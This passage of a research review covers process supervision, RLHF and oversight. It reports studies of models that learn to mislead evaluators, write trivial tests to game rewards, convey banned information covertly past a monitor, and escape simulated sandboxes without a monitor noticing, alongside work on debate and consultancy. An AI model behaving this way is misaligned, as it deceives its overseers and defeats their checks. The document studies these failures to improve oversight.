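*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, competition-level problems and far more step labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. They knew the right final answer but didn't see a worked solution. The researchers mostly gave them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, so that the labellers wouldn't spend time on obvious errors. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

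The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A ten-step solution with 0.98 for every step scores 0.82. If one step drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08, whereas an average would fall only from 0.98 to 0.89. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that averaging step scores in a ranking of AI models gave the lowest-ranked model about 77% of the top score, because sound steps earned partial credit even in flawed solutions.

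Lightman and colleagues tested two reward models, one trained on step labels and one on answer labels, by having each pick one solution per problem from a large set. The step-trained model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The answer-trained model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%. The 9-point gap between the two models has a rough 95% interval of about 1 to 17 points.

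Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison, training smaller reward models on identical solutions labelled by the large step-trained model instead of people. Step labels again gave better results, whatever the amount of data. In a third condition, the large model labelled each solution only as a whole, so it could reject right answers with faulty reasoning. This worked better than checking final answers but not as well as labelling steps. Mistakes that cancel out and leave a right answer therefore explain only part of the advantage of step labels, and the rest seems to come from knowing where a solution went wrong.

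The experiment shows that feedback on steps trains a better judge of finished work, which is useful for accept-or-reject oversight. The model that wrote the solutions never learned from any of these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding steps makes the solver reason better.

The labels also had limits. Labellers qualified by matching the researchers on 75% of screening questions. They could label a subtly misleading step "neutral", and the best-performing scoring rule counted neutral steps as correct.

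Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw similar rates of wrong answers with outcome and process supervision because the Uesato study had few step labels. In Lightman and colleagues' own data, a little process supervision also gave similar results to a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only as more step labels were added.

### What developers reward now

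Before answering, reasoning models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work towards the answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recalls results from mid-2023 that convinced the company it could train pretrained models to form their own chains of thought on a large scale. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward.

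Training can reward the outcome alone when a program can check the result. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described training its R1-Zero model this way, by checking final answers to mathematics and coding problems and requiring a fixed format, without scoring the steps. The largest US developers don't publish their full methods, so outsiders can't tell how much they reward individual steps.

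This fits the advice of Uesato and colleagues, who favour outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback otherwise. For instance, a program can check a sum but not whether the assumptions behind a sales forecast are sensible.

Researchers still use step scores to check finished work, including outside mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a reward model for laboratory protocols in biology. The model found 70% of the faulty steps and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. It also caught 80% of the flawed protocols and wrongly rejected 9.4% of the sound ones. But a reward model trained on outcome labels was almost as good at sorting flawed protocols from sound ones, scoring 91.8 to BioPRM's 93.5 on a scale up to 100. Step labels would therefore add little for someone who only has to approve or refuse a protocol,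 but they would be more useful to someone who has to repair it, by showing where to look.

*ContextPRM* (2025) gives an example about gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. A model chose the wrong answer because it mistakenly ruled out a statement about voter turnout. The paper's new reward model dropped its score from 1.00 to 0.48 at that step and to 0.01 at the conclusion. An earlier reward model gave the step 0.94 and the conclusion 0.82. The researchers picked this example themselves, so it can't show how often the method works.

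*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) used step scores to choose among eight solutions to logic problems. With solutions from one family of models, choosing by step score gave a right answer 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 54.0% for choosing the most common answer. With solutions from another family, choosing the most common answer did better on four of seven datasets. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) calls it an open question whether process supervision in mathematics carries over to fields such as medicine and law, where the steps of reasoning are less clear and people can disagree about what counts as an error.

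### What training on approval can teach

When no program can check the result, developers often train on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their judgments, and the main model learns to score well with the reward model. If people approve some wrong answers, the main model can improve its score by producing more answers like them.

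Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without instructions to deceive. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The 35 reading evaluators and 10 programming evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

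The detection rates below are 100% minus the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

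The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first reading experiment, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, up from 42.9% before, which is worse than random guessing.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before, but the outputs had changed. In the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, while the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, but the model's code was harder to follow and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. One of the trained model's programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often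 failed the evaluators' first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models gave more right answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem seems to be the imperfect reward more than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment has limits. The models had about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests instead of using human verdicts, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own. This stand-in matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's, but it makes the programming result weaker evidence about training on approval.

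Even so, the mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the model. A more capable model might make fewer errors, but the errors that survive training would still be those that reviewers tend to miss. This can also happen without the model having any aims of its own, whereas the Oregon officials deliberately proposed budgets that voters would barely accept.

Wen and colleagues asked people only to judge each finished output, and suggest that more detailed feedback might work better. But people can also approve a bad step because it looks good, so process supervision doesn't remove the problem.

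### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

Even when steps are rewarded, ordinary reinforcement learning still gives an early step credit for everything that follows, so a model can learn a harmless-looking first step because it makes cheating easier later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), that removes this incentive.

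Let rₜ be the immediate reward for step t. Ordinary training chooses the action at that step to maximise

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where T is the last step. MONA drops the later rewards and adds aₜ, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, so it maximises

rₜ + aₜ.

The agent takes an action, and the overseer scores it on whether it looks like a good way to proceed. Training uses only this score to adjust how the agent chooses that action. The overseer scores the next action separately. If the first action later leads to a very good result, the agent gets no extra reward. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through the overseer's judgment of each step.

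In one of the test environments, an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered enough cases. The score for the code depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Total for the first step, ordinary training | Total for the first step, MONA |
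|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent toward the easy tests, but MONA gives it no reason to prefer them, so the overseer doesn't have to notice that they are too easy.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, using a Gemini 1.5 Flash model they had told to program badly so that training could improve it. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests it had never seen. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on those tests. Both agents received the same scores for each step, so the difference came from how the training used those scores.

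A company that looked only at measured reward would have picked the worse agent, and so would a reviewer with a veto who relied on the agent's own tests.

MONA works only if the overseer's score doesn't depend on the actual outcome. In another environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and the result determined the score. The agent started cheating again because it learned to influence the copy. The overseer therefore has to score without seeing results, although people in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju were better at judging results than plans. A forecast during training can be more careful than those participants' judgments of plans, since developers can take their time, consult experts or even set up a research project.

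MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer, like those in Wen and colleagues' reading task, is also a single step, so MONA wouldn't remove the incentive to write one.

The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by how promising they looked would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss to avoid harmful strategies that nobody understands. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and thought better monitoring was the first thing to try.

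The trade-off is the same as in the simple repair model. If unfamiliar strategies are mostly good and failures do little harm, restricting a model to strategies its overseer understands wastes much of its ability. The restriction makes more sense when a bad strategy could do serious harm before anyone recognised it.

### When training rewards acceptable reasoning

A chain of thought can give an overseer an early warning, for example if a model writes that it will fake a test result. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also see promise in this monitoring, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

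The main objection to rewarding visible reasoning during training is that a model penalised for writing about bad intentions can avoid the penalty either by giving up the behaviour or by no longer writing about it. If the penalty depends only on the text, both earn the same reward.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 20 of 100 tasks and says so in its reasoning in 16 of them. Its developers penalise every mention. After training, it takes the shortcut in 12 tasks and mentions it in 2. The penalty reduced the behaviour but made the remaining cases much harder to find. Someone reading the reasoning would see a drop from 16 cases to 2, while hidden cases rose from 4 to 10.

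Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that a written chain of reasoning needn't match the process inside the model, and traces shown to users have the same weakness. This possible mismatch is a much stronger objection when developers use the text as evidence of what the model intends to do than when the steps themselves are the product. A student who reads a worked solution needs correct steps, however the model produced them.

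Farquhar and colleagues observed hidden reasoning in an experiment on loan applications. An agent first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

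With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it received almost no penalties. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications, a teacher earning $61,468 a year with expenses of $61,113 asked for $5,000. The rewritten text described her finances favourably when she was Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English. Nationality had no such effect on the MONA agent's decisions.

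This shows that a model can pass information through text that looks acceptable to a monitor, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the agent still used tone instead. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

Developers can avoid this pressure by using the chain of thought only for monitoring and leaving it out of the reward, but they then lose a way to correct bad reasoning directly. If they respond to the monitor's alarms by changing the training until the alarms stop, they may still select for reasoning that reveals less.

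### Models that write less of their reasoning down

Visible reasoning can also lose its value when nobody penalises it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) examines two model abilities that could make the reasoning less useful: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

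The first ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, before any reinforcement learning. Some changes to a model's design improve it further. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second ability. The researchers call both abilities imperfect indicators, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish such data.

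The effect of later training on control is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text and got worse with more training after the initial stage. The November study found that reinforcement learning can improve this control, so the details of training probably matter.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from these tests that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

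A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without instructions.

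Process supervision depends on written steps, so it is more limited when a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything. The model's solution may then contain few steps for a person to mark, or steps that it wrote after settling on the answer. Developers can still require a full written solution and reward its correctness. That would help a reader check the answer but tell them less about how the model reached it.

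MONA is less exposed to this problem because it can score actions such as writing a test or changing a file. But an overseer who can't rely on the model's reasoning has less information for predicting an action's consequences.

Monitoring only a model's actions can also miss failures. In another of the institute's tests, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Although this pre-release version lacked its usual safeguards, it refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

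## Judges who question a more capable AI

An overseer who can't rely on an AI's written reasoning can still ask it questions. Research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors, tests how much that helps. In the usual experiment, a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, has to answer a question but lacks some information or skill that the AI has. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can score the judge's answer.

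The judge can get help from the AI in several ways. In open dialogue, she asks an AI assistant whatever she likes. In consultancy, one AI argues for a single answer, and the experimenters usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers.

Whatever kind of help the judge gets, she ends by picking an answer, which is close to accepting or rejecting the AI's claim. A judge who can ask questions also steers the inquiry by influencing which evidence comes up, although she can't change the answer that a consultant or debater defends.

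### Open dialogue with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people multiple-choice questions that were hard for them and for their AI assistant. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question on a story of about 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it.

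| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants reported several ways of cross-examining the assistant. They asked about individual facts before asking the whole question, so that a confident wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also asked it whether each option was true or false, clearing its memory between questions, to see whether it contradicted itself. For the story, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

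Each result in the study comes from only four people, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person in each group who had done very well without help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they got feedback on their methods faster than a real overseer usually would.

Cross-examination may not have produced the gains. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam results and found that participants were less likely to be right when a conversation went beyond one turn. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and taken the assistant's word on the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, even if questioning never exposes an error. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that questioning did harm.

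Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, using questions few of them could answer unaided, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions with two possible answers each. The AI assistant had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The instructions included the cross-examination methods from the earlier study. People's accuracy rose from about 55% before they talked with the assistant to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the assistant's answers.

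The assistant was wrong in 192 cases, and participants gave the right answer in 72 of them, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. Their d′ was therefore about 0.6, the same as for the programmers who judged AI-written assertions.

Questioning exposed the error in only some of the 72 successes. In 40, participants got the assistant to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. In 20, the assistant changed its mind and argued for the right answer during the conversation. The other 12 included slips and guesses. Questioning therefore exposed the error in only about a fifth of all the cases where there was one.

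Half of the participants also read the assistant's arguments for both answers before they began. This half were right more often than the others when the assistant was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not clearly better (73% versus 69%).

### Does it matter who asks the questions?

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The experts were people, many of them from a university debating team, who had read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. They could show the judge short verified quotations, and the judge could question them after each round and decided when to stop. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the evidence, so being able to ask questions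 was often not enough to bring it out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, came closer to isolating the effect of the judge's questions. They used similar stories but made GPT-4-Turbo the expert. The judges were 21 trained people, who gave 953 verdicts. Each protocol had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version.

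| | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Nobody questions the debaters | The judge can question them after each round |
| Consultancy | Another AI questions the consultant | The judge questions the consultant |

Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they had no help. Accuracy was identical in static and interactive debate, and didn't differ significantly between the two versions of consultancy. The debate result is more informative about the effect of asking questions, because both versions of consultancy included questions and differed only in who asked them.

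This is good evidence that questions add little to a debate of this kind. The published error rates imply about 240 debates in each version, so a true difference of more than about 6 percentage points in either direction is unlikely. That margin would be somewhat wider if it accounted for repeated judges and stories.

One likely reason is that the opposing debater already looks for evidence against its rival on the judge's behalf. It has read the story and can search for the passage that refutes the rival, while the judge doesn't know what evidence she is missing. A judge in a consultancy has no opposing debater to help her. In 74% of the wrong verdicts there, she failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. If she asks whether any passage supports the other answer and the consultant offers none, she can't tell whether none exists or the consultant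 is hiding one.

The judges in this experiment also had no relevant knowledge of their own, so the result is weak evidence about overseers who have some, such as the manager who remembers the one-time order.

Asking questions hasn't helped AI judges in debates either. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse in interactive debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) left questions out of its main experiments after preliminary tests with a newer model showed no significant effect.

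### When the AI chooses what to defend

Consultancy looks bad when the experimenter assigns the AI the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always agrees scores only 50%. Real assistants usually defend their own answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested consultancy both with assigned answers and with answers the AI chose, on nine tasks that included mathematics, science and questions about images. All the judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the model they were judging.

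When the experts were assigned answers to defend, debate again gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Compared with answering without help, debate made most judges more accurate when the experts had a text that the judges couldn't see, but judges who could read the text themselves did better still. On the other tasks, the benefit was small or absent.

When the consultant chose its own answer, the judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. On text questions without a hidden source, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would be just as accurate but catch no errors. When a second AI argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

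Elasky and colleagues avoided some of those false alarms by letting the second AI agree with the first. One model attempted a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second model (the critic) said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged. In three of five combinations of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many right ones it rejected. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the objection for itself. In the other two combinations, the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it, and accuracy didn't improve.

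Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit. AI critics can similarly help people who review code. For tasks like these, a company might gain more from a second opinion on finished work than from a long exchange with the AI that produced it.

An exchange may help very weak judges more than stronger ones. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average than they did with debate, but the stronger ones did about 3% worse.

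### Human judges and newer models

In two recent experiments, people judged claims about the real world instead of answering questions about a hidden story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence more than debate did (20.0% against 9.9%).

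*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier human experiments. The 507 participants judged claims about little-known technologies, and about half started with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultancy.

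The first change is statistically significant, but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, the final gap of 9 percentage points has a rough 95% interval from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 points in favour of debate.

After debate, people were also far less accurate than Khan and colleagues' judges, who reached 88%. Those judges were trained, and they could trust the quotations because a program had checked them against the story. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse when the debaters could offer only arguments. People who read two plausible accounts of an unfamiliar technology have little to check them against.

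Combining independent verdicts improved accuracy more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues took a vote among people who had read the same debate, the group's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Other participants discussed a debate after reading it and giving their verdicts, but the discussion did not make those verdicts more accurate.

The newer results support the finding that people judge better after hearing both sides, though the improvement was smaller, but they don't support the hope that talking to one AI is enough. Participants in Carro and colleagues' debate groups read finished debates, so the experiment doesn't retest whether judges do better when they ask their own questions.

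### From two answers to one hidden flaw

Most of these experiments show the judge two answers and guarantee that one is right. A manager checking a sales forecast has no corrected version to compare it with, and the flaw may be in one step out of a hundred.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much harder that is. If a judge picks the right one of two answers 88% of the time, her sensitivity is

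d′ = √2 × z(0.88) ≈ 1.7.

The table assumes that she is as sensitive when she looks at a single answer as when she looks at a single step. In practice she might be better at one than the other.

| Task | Right by guessing | Right with d′ of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers | 50% | 88% |
| Accept or reject one answer, when half are wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Find the one flawed step among 20 | 5% | 44% |
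| Find the one flawed step among 100 | 1% | 22% |

The 80% is close to the 78% that Khan and colleagues measured in consultancy, where the judge hears a case for only one answer. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that some of debate's advantage comes simply from having two cases to compare.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a score based only on verdicts won't show this. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, provides five datasets that record where each error is or what is wrong, so researchers can check whether a judge found the real flaw.

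| Field | Material | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, engineering and finance | 95 expert solutions | An AI inserted them and the researchers reviewed them |
| Medicine | 319 AI answers to exam questions | The AI's own mistakes |
| Law, surgery and Lojban | 452 AI arguments | The AI's own mistakes, including in arguments for wrong answers |
| Biology, chemistry and physics | 191 questions with sound and flawed solutions | An AI drafted them and experts made many harder to spot |
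| Programming | 648 programs, about half with a bug | An AI inserted them, and the same model then missed them |

Recchia and colleagues tested leading models from late 2024 and early 2025 on these datasets. The models' ability to find errors varied considerably, and human experts did better than the best model on some tasks. An AI critic that works well in one field may therefore work poorly in another.

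A correct verdict can rest on a bad argument. For each program in the programming data, the researchers had GPT-4 argue for the correct verdict, whether "sound" or "flawed". Programmers found problems in 323 of those 648 arguments. A judge persuaded by a bad argument that a flawed program was flawed would be right to reject the program, but she might then ask for the wrong repair.

In other fields, even experts disagree about what counts as a flaw. Reviewers disagreed about 16% of the sentences on Lojban and 23% of those on evidence law. Doctors spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, but in 97 of the 319 cases neither of the two doctors chose the official answer. This makes detection rates harder to measure than in programming.

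The layout of an AI's work can help people find errors in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who checked an AI's reasoning in an interactive graph identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who read it as ordinary text. They could explore the explanation but not change the work, so someone who can only approve or refuse the work could use such a graph too.

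Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that passing a check supports an AI's claim only if the check had a known chance of exposing an error no matter how cleverly the AI answered. Asking for clarification doesn't meet that standard, although it may show the judge what to check next.

One example is an AI that says a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can pick a requirement at random, such as a speaker's free hours, and check it against the records. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks one, one random check has a 2% chance of finding the conflict, and ten different checks have a 20% chance. If the schedule breaks ten requirements, ten different checks have about a 92% chance of finding at least one conflict.

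Random questions therefore expose careless work well but often miss a single flaw. More checks would help, but as with checkpoints, they would also raise the risk of rejecting a sound schedule. An organiser who happens to know that one speaker's flight lands at noon can instead check that speaker's slot directly.
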